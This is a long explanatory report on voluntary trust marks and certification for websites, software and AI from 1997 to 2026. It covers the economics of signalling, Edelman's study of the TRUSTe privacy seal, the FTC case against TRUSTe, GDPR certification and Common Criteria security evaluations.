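# Voluntary trust marks and certification for software and AI: uptake, rigour and market reward, 1997 to 2026

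## What a trust mark claims and how to judge one

A trust mark is a seal or label showing outsiders that a product, service or organisation meets stated criteria. Electrical goods and food have carried such marks for generations. Since 1997 companies, standards bodies and governments have also offered them for websites, software, internet-connected devices and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these schemes began as voluntary, meaning that a firm applies because it expects to benefit and breaks no law by staying out.

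Trust marks exist because buyers often cannot see what they most need to know about a product. Someone choosing a baby monitor with a camera can compare prices and picture quality before paying, but cannot check in the shop whether strangers can break into the video feed. They may own the monitor for years without finding out.

### The lemons problem

Sellers usually know more than buyers about what they are selling, and *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows, with the example of used cars, how this can drive good products off the market. An owner who has driven a car for a while knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects average quality, which is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars tend to keep them. The average quality of the cars still on sale then drops, buyers offer less,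 and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

Akerlof showed with an example that this can go on until nothing sells. Suppose the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at x and buyers value it at 1.5x, so a sale at any price in between would benefit both sides. At a price p, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them, and the average quality of those cars is p/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same holds at every price, so no car changes hands. If both sides could see the quality, trade would resume. Akerlof therefore counted the honest business that never takes place as a cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose.

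*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI. A company that pays for safety teams and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) cannot charge more for its product if a careless rival uses the same marketing language. Publishing more information is an imperfect remedy, the paper argues, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives material to competitors and plaintiffs, while a silent company does not. The paper also cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that stronger responsible-AI practices made financial success more likely but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and the paper argues for certification, but the pattern fits Akerlof's model, with investors valuing a quality they cannot observe.

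### When a mark helps

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, among them guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates such as diplomas. A certificate works only if good sellers can get it more easily than bad ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with education. In its example, workers in one group are worth 1 to an employer and workers in the other are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers stay out if y* is above 1, and the more productive ones qualify if y*/2 is below 1, meaning y* is below 2. A threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, while both groups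 qualify if it is below 1 and neither does if it is above 2.

The same reasoning applies to a security mark. A software company that already fixes its flaws promptly pays little more than the assessor's fee, while a careless one must also change how it works before it can pass. If the mark requires only a fee and a completed form, both companies can get it equally easily, so it doesn't help buyers tell them apart.

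Real schemes never sort perfectly, so a looser test is needed. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived one from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Let t mean that a seller is trustworthy and s that the seller is certified. P(t) is the buyer's confidence in the seller before seeing the mark, and P(t|s) is the buyer's confidence afterwards. P(s|t) is the share of trustworthy sellers that hold the mark, and P(s|not t) is the share of untrustworthy sellers that hold it. Bayes' rule gives:

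P(t|s) = P(s|t) P(t) / [P(s|t) P(t) + P(s|not t) P(not t)]

The mark raises confidence if P(t|s) is greater than P(t). Dividing both sides by P(t) and multiplying by the denominator turns that condition into:

P(s|t) > P(s|t) P(t) + P(s|not t) P(not t)

Subtracting P(s|t) P(t) from both sides leaves P(s|t) P(not t) on the left, because 1 − P(t) equals P(not t). Dividing by P(not t) then gives:

P(s|t) > P(s|not t)

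A mark helps buyers identify trustworthy sellers only if those sellers hold it more often than untrustworthy ones, and the size of the gap matters. Suppose 90% of sellers are trustworthy. If 60% of the trustworthy sellers and 20% of the others hold the mark, a certified seller has about a 96% chance of being trustworthy. If 50% of the others hold it, the chance is about 92%, barely above the 90% for sellers overall.

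A scheme can fail this test even when its assessors do a reasonable job, because the share of sellers holding a mark depends on how many apply as well as how many applicants pass. A famous and well-liked company may see no need for a seal, while an unknown company with something to hide has a strong reason to want one. Economists call this adverse selection when worse parties are more likely than better ones to seek the mark, and a strict assessor may not be able to make up for it. Edelman found that TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal for websites, failed the test.

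### From the standard to the certificate

Most schemes follow the same sequence of steps, and *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the terms for them. A scheme starts with specified requirements, usually in a published standard. An assessor collects evidence about the product or organisation, and someone reviews that evidence and decides whether it demonstrates that the requirements are met. If it does, the scheme issues a statement of conformity, which is called certification when it comes from an independent body. Surveillance means repeating some of the checks later to keep the statement valid. The body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it. ISO writes many of the standards but tells prospective applicants that it does not certify anyone itself, and that outside certification bodies do.

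A weakness at any step carries through to the certificate. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. If the aim is electrical safety but the standard covers only the cord and not the heating element, a certificate does not achieve that aim, however carefully the laboratory tested the cord. Readers of a certificate therefore need to know its scope. They should also know that, under ISO's definition, a statement of conformity does not in itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

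Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or test laboratory is competent to do its work. A national body usually grants it. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which is the only body the government recognises for assessing certifiers, according to its *Why leave your certification to chance?* (2022). The national bodies evaluate one another against a common standard. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) has coordinated this peer evaluation since 1 January 2026, when it replaced two older international organisations. No authority stands above the national bodies, and Carnahan and Phelps note that these bodies declare their own conformity with the standard that governs them. Accreditation is optional. ISO advises customers to look for it but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

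### Who checks, and what they check

The weakest form of assurance is usually self-declaration, where the applicant states that its product meets the requirements and outsiders check little or none of the claim. Carnahan and Phelps consider it suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties deter false claims, or where someone can take bad products off the market. ISO counts a consultant's work as the supplier's own if the supplier controls it, so hiring one does not make a self-declaration stronger. Customers can also check products themselves, as large companies do when they audit their suppliers, but each customer then repeats the same work. An independent assessment avoids this repetition, provided the assessor has no stake in the product as its maker or user.

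Independent assessment involves testing, auditing or, in many schemes, both. In a test, a laboratory measures a characteristic by a set procedure, for instance by trying to extract a secret key from a chip. In an audit, the assessor compares records and other evidence with requirements fixed in advance. Some audits produce a report instead of a certificate. SOC 2, a security audit common among American software suppliers, results in an attestation report, in which an auditor gives an opinion on an organisation's own description of its controls.

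Marks also differ in whether they assess an organisation's management or a product. Many certificates rest on a management-system standard, which sets out how an organisation should run its processes. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for bodies that issue such certificates, describes them as assurance that an organisation has implemented a system for managing the relevant aspects of its activities, in line with its own policy and the standard. Such a certificate is evidence about the product only to the extent that good management leads to good products. A product mark rests on an examination of the product itself, often a sample or a particular version.

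Papakonstantinou and colleagues want marks to also cover outcomes, meaning a system's effects on people once it is in use. They argue that an AI system can score well on tests before release and still bring no benefit, or do gradual harm, in a hospital or a bank. Outcomes are closest to what buyers care about, but they are the hardest to certify because the evidence appears only after the buyer has had to decide.

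### Who pays the assessor

In nearly all voluntary schemes the party under assessment pays the assessor, which is known as the issuer-pays model. This lets schemes run without public money, but it also gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Edelman noted that a web seal operator collected a fee for each site it approved and nothing for a site it refused, and that tougher rules would have discouraged both renewals and new applicants. Some certifiers charge for the assessment whatever the result, but a refusal still costs them the yearly fees that would have followed. In its guidance to certifiers, Accredia (2020), the Italian accreditation body, treats paying clients as a potential threat to impartiality and dependence on one important client as a particular risk.

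The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, covering 473 plants. Half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. A technical agency repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

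Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors at the reformed plants were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The difference remained in a comparison of the same auditors' work at both kinds of plant, so it did not come from using more honest people. The reformed plants also cut their emissions.

Gujarat already barred audit firms from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, but these rules had not prevented the false passes. The experiment changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone. It also studied compulsory audits of factories, and a voluntary certifier with a brand to protect might behave better.

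Reputation is the usual answer to the issuer-pays problem. If a certifier approves bad products, buyers should stop believing its mark, and sellers should then stop paying for it. Edelman explained that this can take a long time because some buyers learn slowly and others never learn. A scheme that starts with trustworthy members can therefore benefit from their reputation for years while it admits less trustworthy ones.

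Legal liability would work faster if certifiers accepted it, but the two seal operators Edelman studied both disclaimed it in their terms of use. He also reported that lawsuits over bad judgements by credit-rating agencies and financial auditors had mixed results.

Accreditation rules deal with the more obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't change who pays the certifier. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, does not let a salesperson who earns money from a positive decision take part in that client's certification. If a consultancy with ties to a certifier has advised a client on its management system, the recognised remedy in its *Question 33.1 Impartiality* is for the certifier to wait at least two years before assessing that system.

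Insurers have a more direct interest in finding out whether a mark predicts anything, because an insurer that offers a discount to certified firms loses money if those firms have as many accidents as the rest. It can find out only where claims are frequent enough to compare. Akerlof's analysis also applies to insurance itself, because as premiums rise, the customers who remain are increasingly those who expect to claim.

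### Uptake, rigour and market reward

Three measures make it possible to compare schemes as different as a website seal and an AI certificate. The first, uptake, is the share of eligible products or organisations that hold the mark. Scheme operators tend to publish the number of certificates issued, but a thousand certificates would cover half of a market of two thousand firms and almost none of a market of five million. The number eligible is often uncertain, and a scheme looks more successful if its operator defines the eligible group narrowly. When uptake is very low, buyers also learn almost nothing about a seller from the absence of a mark.

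Rigour is how well a scheme keeps out or removes those who do not meet its criteria. Its signs are refusals, withdrawals and faults that the certifier finds before outsiders do, all of which need careful interpretation. A scheme with no refusals may be lax, or its weaker applicants may have dropped out before the decision. Withdrawals include holders who asked to leave. The most convincing evidence is an independent repeat of the assessor's work, as in Gujarat, but few schemes have faced one.

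Market reward is the gain from holding a mark, in sales, prices, contracts won or insurance terms. Edelman cites a study of price-comparison websites by Michael Baye and John Morgan, which found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Simple comparisons like this can mislead because firms with a mark may also have other qualities that customers like. A more reliable method is to show the seal to some visitors at random and compare sales, which Edelman points out any online seller can do.

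A reward does not prove that a mark is rigorous, because trusting buyers will pay for a meaningless one. But the size of the reward does limit how rigorous a voluntary mark can be. In Spence's example, the gain from qualifying was 1, and once the cost to the better group exceeded that, nobody qualified. A stricter scheme therefore needs a larger reward if good firms are to join. Sometimes a law or a large customer supplies that reward by making the mark a condition of doing business. High uptake then reflects the requirement and is little evidence of how firms would have valued the mark on its own.

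## Privacy seals from TRUSTe to the European Data Protection Seal, 1997 to 2026

American internet companies backed the first privacy seals in the late 1990s, both to win shoppers' trust and to avoid a privacy law. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, surveyed more than 1,400 commercial websites. In its broadest sample, 92% of sites collected personal information, but only 14% told visitors anything about what they did with it. The FTC concluded that self-regulation was not yet effective. It asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy and presented a model for a wider law in case the industry didn't improve.

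TRUSTe, the first privacy seal for websites, started on 10 June 1997. Its founders were the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and CommerceNet, an industry consortium. According to Edelman, the companies behind it preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening. In March 1999 the Council of Better Business Bureaus, the umbrella body for local bureaus that handle complaints about American businesses, launched a competing seal called BBBOnLine.

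### The FTC gives the seals more time

The FTC reported to Congress again four months later. The commissioners approved the staff report, *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), by three votes to one. It described self-regulation as the least intrusive and most efficient way to protect privacy, and advised against a general privacy law for the time being.

The evidence of progress came mainly from two surveys by Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University. In a sample of 361 busy sites, 66% posted at least one statement about their use of personal information. Only 10% addressed all four principles that the FTC considered essential: notice (telling people what a site collects and why), choice (letting them refuse further uses), access (letting them see and correct their data) and security. The trade journalist Rachel Chalmers pointed out that supporters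 of self-regulation, including TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, had paid for both surveys.

FTC staff wrote that the seals covered only a handful of sites and that it was too early to judge them. Sheila Anthony, the commissioner who dissented in part, thought it might be time for a law setting minimum standards, according to the FTC's announcement. The majority hoped that large companies would give sites the missing incentive to follow fair information practices. IBM, Microsoft and Disney had recently said they would stop advertising on sites that ignored those practices.

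### What the seals required, checked and charged

At first TRUSTe required only that a site have a privacy policy, according to a 2002 *Wired* article that Edelman cites. In principle, a site could qualify with a policy stating that it sold its visitors' details. From December 1998 TRUSTe's licence agreement set standards for notice, choice, access and security, although some existing members stayed on older terms.

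TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments, which made its seal close to a self-declaration. TRUSTe's staff also read members' privacy statements and watched for changes. To find out whether companies honoured requests to stop using someone's data, they planted traceable entries in members' databases, a technique known as seeding. TRUSTe could send in an outside auditing firm only if it had reason to suspect a breach.

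BBBOnLine asked more of its applicants. A company had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. It also had to fill in a compliance questionnaire, join a dispute-resolution process and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. Staff evaluated each application in detail, which made approval slow and created a backlog. BBBOnLine had promised outside verification but had not introduced it by July 1999.

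Some of TRUSTe's rules added little to what sites already had to do. By the time of Edelman's study, the first rule on its list was that sites must let people unsubscribe from emails, which US anti-spam law already required. TRUSTe also required sites to encrypt credit card numbers, which the card networks required too.

Large companies paid little for seals relative to their sales. In 1999 BBBOnLine charged $150 a year to companies with sales below $1 million and $3,000 to those with sales above $2 billion. Its top fee later rose to $7,000, while TRUSTe's reached $7,999.

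Accountants offered a much more demanding alternative, the CPA WebTrust seal, which required sites to pass an audit by a certified public accountant every quarter. Nineteen sites held it in July 1999 and 28 by May 2000, when more than 1,200 held the TRUSTe seal.

### Uptake in 2000

The first good figures on uptake came from a survey by FTC staff in February and March 2000. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reports that 8% of a random sample of 335 busy American sites displayed a privacy seal. The figure rose to 36% when the staff weighted sites by traffic, because large sites were much more likely to display one. Among 91 of the 100 most visited sites, the share was 45%.

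Sites with seals had better privacy statements than the average site. Of the 27 sites with seals in the random sample, 52% addressed all four principles, compared with 20% of all the sites in the sample that collected personal information. Among the most visited sites, the figures were closer, at 56% and 42%. Almost half of the sites with seals did not address all four principles, even though the test was very lenient. Staff gave a site credit for access if it let visitors update an email address, and credit for security if it made any statement about security. They examined only what sites wrote, so the survey could not show whether the sites followed their own statements.

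The FTC then changed its mind and, by three votes to two, asked Congress for a law requiring consumer websites to follow the four principles, with seals in a supporting role. Orson Swindle, one of the dissenters, objected that the FTC had not weighed the law's costs against its benefits. Congress did not pass such a law. In 2015 the White House was still proposing a consumer privacy bill that would rely heavily on industry codes of conduct.

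### Edelman's test of TRUSTe

Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how certified sites behaved, regardless of what their policies promised. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems entered a new email address in every sign-up form they found and counted the messages each address received. They also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Other tests checked for excessive pop-ups, scams, attacks on the visitor's browser and links to other bad sites.

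Edelman matched these ratings with the membership lists of both seals. His sample was about half a million of the most popular websites, as measured by traffic data from a large American internet provider.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Share not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
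| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The same counts show how the seal fails the Bayes condition, under which trustworthy sites must hold a mark more often than untrustworthy ones:

P(s|t) = 874 / (874 + 515,309) = 0.17%

P(s|not t) = 50 / (50 + 13,148) = 0.38%

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were slightly less likely to be trustworthy: a visitor could be 97.5% confident in one of these sites before looking for a seal, but should have been only 94.6% confident after seeing TRUSTe's. TRUSTe had 874 trustworthy members and 50 untrustworthy ones. It would have needed to keep out or expel 28 of the 50, leaving about 22, for its seal not to be a warning sign.

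Edelman checked whether other differences between the two groups explained the result. It remained statistically significant when he controlled for each site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. TRUSTe's members also tended to run complex sites, which could fail automated tests in more ways than simple pages could, so he repeated the analysis using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The association was weaker but still significant.

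Edelman then used old lists from the Internet Archive to track changes in TRUSTe's membership. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, nor were any of its 61 members that July. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006, when TRUSTe had 1,554 members. The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% for popular certified sites, apparently because the lists included every member, while only 924 certified sites were among the popular ones. The rise fits Edelman's theory that the reputation of a seal's first members can sustain it for years. The early figures are weak evidence, though, because even at the 2.5% rate found among uncertified sites, a group of 61 would contain only one or two untrustworthy sites. Edelman also had to judge past members by their later conduct, since SiteAdvisor had no ratings from 1998.

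TRUSTe rarely punished its members. Its fact sheet listed two revoked certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its operations or privacy statement, and none led to an on-site audit or a revocation. TRUSTe stopped updating its public list of complaints in June 2004 and resumed in spring 2006, after a draft of Edelman's paper had circulated.

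Some of TRUSTe's founders had lost faith in it by then. Esther Dyson, one of them, called it "a little too corporate" and said it lacked the courage to criticise violations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had told the FTC in 1999 that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation.

### Objections to the study

SiteAdvisor tested for many practices that TRUSTe did not regulate. A member could bundle advertising software with its downloads or send users hundreds of emails a week without breaking any TRUSTe rule. The study therefore does not show that certified sites broke their privacy promises more often than other sites. Edelman replied that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That makes his test a reasonable measure of what the seal was worth to visitors, but a less fair one of TRUSTe's assessors, who could not fail a site for conduct outside the standard.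 Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he had a possible interest in showing that its ratings were useful.

Studies of privacy policies measure something closer to what TRUSTe certified, but their findings conflict. The FTC's survey in 2000 found that sites with seals had better policies. Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, whose work Edelman cites, scored 200 sites by hand and found that the policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection.

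TRUSTe (2006) answered Edelman on its blog in September 2006. It wrote that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every site that succeeded had to change its policies, practices or website first. It described SiteAdvisor as a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said the tool sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. TRUSTe acknowledged that it tended to make the opposite error.

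If these figures are right, TRUSTe's entry check was more than a formality. The main finding could still hold, because a scheme that rejects one applicant in eight can have worse members than average if its seal appeals most to companies that need reassuring publicity.

TRUSTe also disputed some of Edelman's four examples of certified sites. Two of them were Direct Revenue, whose advertising software often installed itself without consent, and MaxMoolah, where signing up with one email address brought 485 messages a week. TRUSTe said that both had left the programme, and that it had listed a third site, FunWebProducts, by mistake and had never certified it. The fourth, a maker of tracking software called Webhancer, was still a member and would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. A TRUSTe representative added in a comment that some companies had left because Edelman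 had pointed them out, which supports his view that outsiders were finding the problems.

The two sides also disagreed about Gratis Internet, a company that offered "free" gifts. Edelman wrote that TRUSTe investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, and that New York's attorney general later found the company had sold the details of 7.2 million users in violation of its own privacy policy. TRUSTe replied that it had publicly expelled Gratis before the attorney general sued. Both accounts may be true if the expulsion came after the first investigation.

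A reader's comment under TRUSTe's post listed earlier complaints against Microsoft, Apple and RealNetworks that TRUSTe had set aside because they concerned the companies' software and not their websites. A visitor who saw the seal had no easy way to learn that it didn't cover software.

### BBBOnLine's stricter seal

BBBOnLine's privacy seal did better than TRUSTe's in Edelman's data. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate. The difference was not statistically significant, with or without controls, so it may have been due to chance. At most, these figures support the conclusion that BBBOnLine avoided the adverse selection seen at TRUSTe.

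People in the industry credited BBBOnLine's detailed review of privacy seal applicants, but that review also kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates in total, and it closed the scheme to new applicants before Edelman's paper appeared in 2009. Edelman thought low participation was the likely reason. BBBOnLine also had a seal for general reliability, with about 50,000 members that it checked much less closely. Edelman found these members somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal, but he doubted that the more careful review could work for a much larger group.

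### Later evidence on TRUSTe

TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 and kept growing. Listokin (2015), in *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, examined sites that were among the 10,000 most visited in 2015 and had also existed in 2007. About 4% of them had TRUSTe certification. She measured performance by reported data breaches and by TrustGauge, a website trust score from which she removed the points given for the TRUSTe seal.

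In a simple comparison, certified sites had better trust scores but more breaches. Both differences partly reflected size, because heavily visited sites were more likely to join and to report a breach. Listokin then matched certified sites with uncertified ones by traffic and industry, and compared how the two groups changed between 2007 and 2015. Relative to the trend at their matched counterparts, sites that gained the seal during this period became almost 5% less likely to earn a good trust score. Breaches also rose more at certified sites.

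Listokin found no sign that the seal improved privacy, but her study is only weak evidence that it did harm. The fall in trust scores did not appear among sites that held the seal in both years, though there were only 58 of these. Breach records depend on what companies report. She also compared several measures of website privacy and found that they barely agreed, which she called discouraging for the whole field.

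### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. According to the complaint, it skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it certified companies and how often. The FTC's commissioners unanimously approved the final order in March 2015.

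TRUSTe did not admit wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said it had carried out its reviews in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*. He said the missed reviews involved companies on multiyear contracts, and that TRUSTe had checked "the vast majority" of those companies every other year.

Even on Babel's account, a visitor who saw the seal could not know whether TRUSTe had looked at the site in the past year. The case is also better evidence about rigour than Edelman's study in one respect, because the FTC judged TRUSTe against its own published promise. It shows that TRUSTe missed reviews, but not how many of the unchecked companies would have failed. The missed reviews began in 2006, eight years before the FTC announced its case, and companies kept paying for the seal during that time.

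### Whether seals raised sales

Companies had a commercial reason to keep paying for seals if shoppers responded to them. The clearest evidence that they did comes from a randomised experiment at one online retailer. *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) analysed 9,098 shopping sessions and found that displaying a seal made shoppers more likely to buy.

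A randomly chosen half of the medicine retailer's customers saw the seal. Among them, the rate at which people with items in their cart completed the purchase rose by about 84%, and revenue by about 113%, according to the University of South Florida's *ISDS Professor Finds Trust Seals Help Business*.

These effects are very large, and there are reasons not to expect them everywhere. A seal company ran the experiment to get evidence it could show potential clients. Its seal came with a money-back guarantee, which privacy seals do not offer. Wolfgang Jank, one of the researchers, noted that shoppers may be more cautious about buying medicines than other goods.

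*Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) draws on a larger set of experiments, covering more than 250,000 transactions at 493 online retailers, again with data from a seal provider. Seals helped small retailers more than large ones and influenced new shoppers more than experienced ones. Displaying more than two seals could make shoppers less likely to complete a purchase.

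An outside check would help buyers most with small, unfamiliar shops, but larger rewards for those shops could also encourage adverse selection.

The evidence for privacy seals is mixed. *The Value of Privacy Assurance* (Hui, Teo and Lee, 2007) reports an experiment on a real company's website in Singapore, run without telling the visitors. More people disclosed personal information when the site had a privacy statement, but adding a privacy seal did not have this effect. *No Free Lunch* (Mai, Menon and Sarkar, 2010) found that online sellers with privacy seals charged more for electronic books, audiobooks and textbooks. The analysis controlled for differences between sellers, but the seals were not assigned at random.

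The experiments show that a seal could raise sales when it promised shoppers their money back, but not that shoppers rewarded privacy certification. None tested whether shoppers could tell a strict seal from a lax one.

### Children's privacy programmes

American law gave seals a more formal role in children's privacy. In October 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers websites aimed at children under 13 and others that knowingly collect data from them. These sites must tell parents what data they collect and, with limited exceptions, get verifiable parental consent before collecting it. Parents can also see their child's data and forbid further use of it.

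The law is compulsory, but it includes a voluntary route to compliance called a safe harbour. An industry group or seal operator writes its own guidelines and submits them to the FTC for approval. Under the rule the FTC proposed in 1999, a site in an approved programme could face the programme's own reviews and penalties instead of a formal FTC investigation. The government provides this benefit, which is more definite than the hope of extra sales from customers.

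Approval also gives the regulator some control over the seal operator. Approved programmes report to the FTC every year. TRUSTe ran one of them, and the order that settled the 2014 case also required TRUSTe to include detailed information about its work on children's sites in these reports and to keep comprehensive records of that work for ten years. Each violation of the order could bring a penalty of up to $16,000.

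The FTC needed to add these duties because the ordinary reporting rules required less. Its announcement did not break down the missed reviews by type of seal, so it is unclear how many involved children's sites. But the case shows that being an approved operator under COPPA did not guarantee good practice in the rest of a seal company's business.

### Certification under the GDPR

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018 and provides for certification in Articles 42 and 43. A scheme owner drafts criteria for handling personal data lawfully. A national data protection authority approves them for use in its country, after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together. If the EDPB itself approves criteria for use across Europe, the result can be a European Data Protection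 Seal.

Certification bodies then assess applicants against the criteria. They need accreditation from the data protection authority, the national accreditation body or both. A certificate lasts at most three years, and the certifier or the authority must withdraw it if the holder no longer meets the criteria. In 1997, by contrast, TRUSTe wrote its own rules and decided whether members met them, with no regulator involved.

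A GDPR certificate covers particular uses of personal data, and not necessarily everything a company does or even the whole of a product, as the consultancy TechGDPR's *GDPR certification* explains. A retailer, for example, could certify its handling of online orders but not its monitoring of staff. Certificates for general information-security management, such as ISO/IEC 27001, do not count as GDPR certification. A certified company has the same legal duties as before, and regulators can still investigate and fine it.

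The European Centre for Certification and Privacy in Luxembourg manages the best-known scheme, Europrivacy. The EDPB approved Europrivacy's criteria as the first European Data Protection Seal in October 2022, according to *EDPB approves first European Data Protection Seals*, a blog post by the compliance software vendor Clym. At that stage, only organisations established in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) could apply.

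Two decisions in April 2026 opened the scheme to companies outside Europe. The first was the EDPB's *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026), adopted on 15 April. It approved updated criteria that also cover organisations outside Europe to which the GDPR applies directly (Digital Watch, *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*). An American shop that sells to customers in France is one example.

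The second decision, Opinion 15/2026, concerns companies abroad that are not subject to the GDPR but receive personal data from Europe. The GDPR restricts such transfers unless the data remains protected after it leaves. PPC Land's *Europrivacy gets EU seal of approval as a data transfer tool* (2026) reports that the receiving company can use a Europrivacy certificate as evidence of that protection under the opinion. Europrivacy was the first European seal that the EDPB approved for this purpose.

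Europrivacy notes that the receiving company must make binding and enforceable commitments as well as hold the certificate. The criteria require the company to assess the risks of the transfer, appoint a data protection officer and suspend transfers if it can no longer meet the standard, according to National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers*.

Some coverage has exaggerated how new the seal is. *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) is a law-firm update on the April decisions, but Europrivacy was first approved in 2022. The EDPB's *Certification* page also lists a December 2024 opinion on approving a competing scheme, Brand Compliance, as a European seal. Between December 2024 and April 2026, the EDPB published at least eight opinions on certification criteria, including ones for national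 schemes in Germany, France, Austria and Greece.

These opinions show that the number of schemes is growing, but not how many organisations have used them. Europrivacy keeps an online registry of its own certificates, but there appears to be no reliable published count across all GDPR schemes, so uptake cannot be calculated. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation in Europe that handles personal data, so even several thousand certificates would cover a very small share of those eligible.

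There is also little evidence about rigour. Approving the criteria in advance and accrediting the certifiers address two obvious weaknesses of the early American seals. But applicants still normally pay the certifier, and nobody appears to have repeated Edelman's test by comparing certified and uncertified organisations.

Europrivacy advertises that certification lowers legal and financial risk and gives companies a competitive advantage. A certificate may help a company that faces a fine, because the GDPR requires regulators to consider approved certification when they set the amount. Its new role in data transfers may be more valuable, because European companies could start asking foreign suppliers for the certificate. But European companies can already meet the transfer rules in other ways, including with the European Commission's standard contract terms, which need no outside assessment.

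## Laboratory-tested security certificates under Common Criteria, 1999 to 2026

Privacy seals rested mostly on documents and questionnaires. Common Criteria, the main international standard for certifying the security of computer products, also requires a licensed laboratory to test the product itself. It grew out of two government standards, the American "Orange Book" and the European ITSEC, and came into force in 1999. Merging them let vendors use one evaluation in several countries, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). Common Criteria is typically used to certify firewalls, operating systems, databases and smart cards.

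### How an evaluation works

The vendor first writes a security target, which lists the product's security functions and specifies which parts the laboratory will evaluate. The laboratory then checks the design documents, sets up the product using the vendor's instructions, tests each claimed function and looks for vulnerabilities. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In Germany this is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), and in the United States it is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). The security target and a summary report become public, but the laboratory's full technical report does not.

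Patel (2026) evaluated network products at an American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and describes the work in *SoK*. In one typical failure, a security target lists twelve encryption options but the device offers only nine. In another, the device accepts a digital credential that the evaluator has deliberately broken. The laboratory catches such faults before certification, which is a sign of rigour, but Patel does not estimate how often this happens.

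Other countries then recognise the result. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, counted 17 countries that issued certificates under the recognition agreement and 14 that only accepted them. However, countries recognise certificates only up to a certain evaluation level.

### Assurance levels and protection profiles

Evaluations traditionally carry an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. Higher levels require more design documents, more thorough testing and a harder search for vulnerabilities. Under the rules on the Common Criteria portal's *Certified Products* page, other countries need only treat a certificate at level 3 or above as level 2, unless the product meets a jointly developed set of requirements, in which case recognition extends to level 4.

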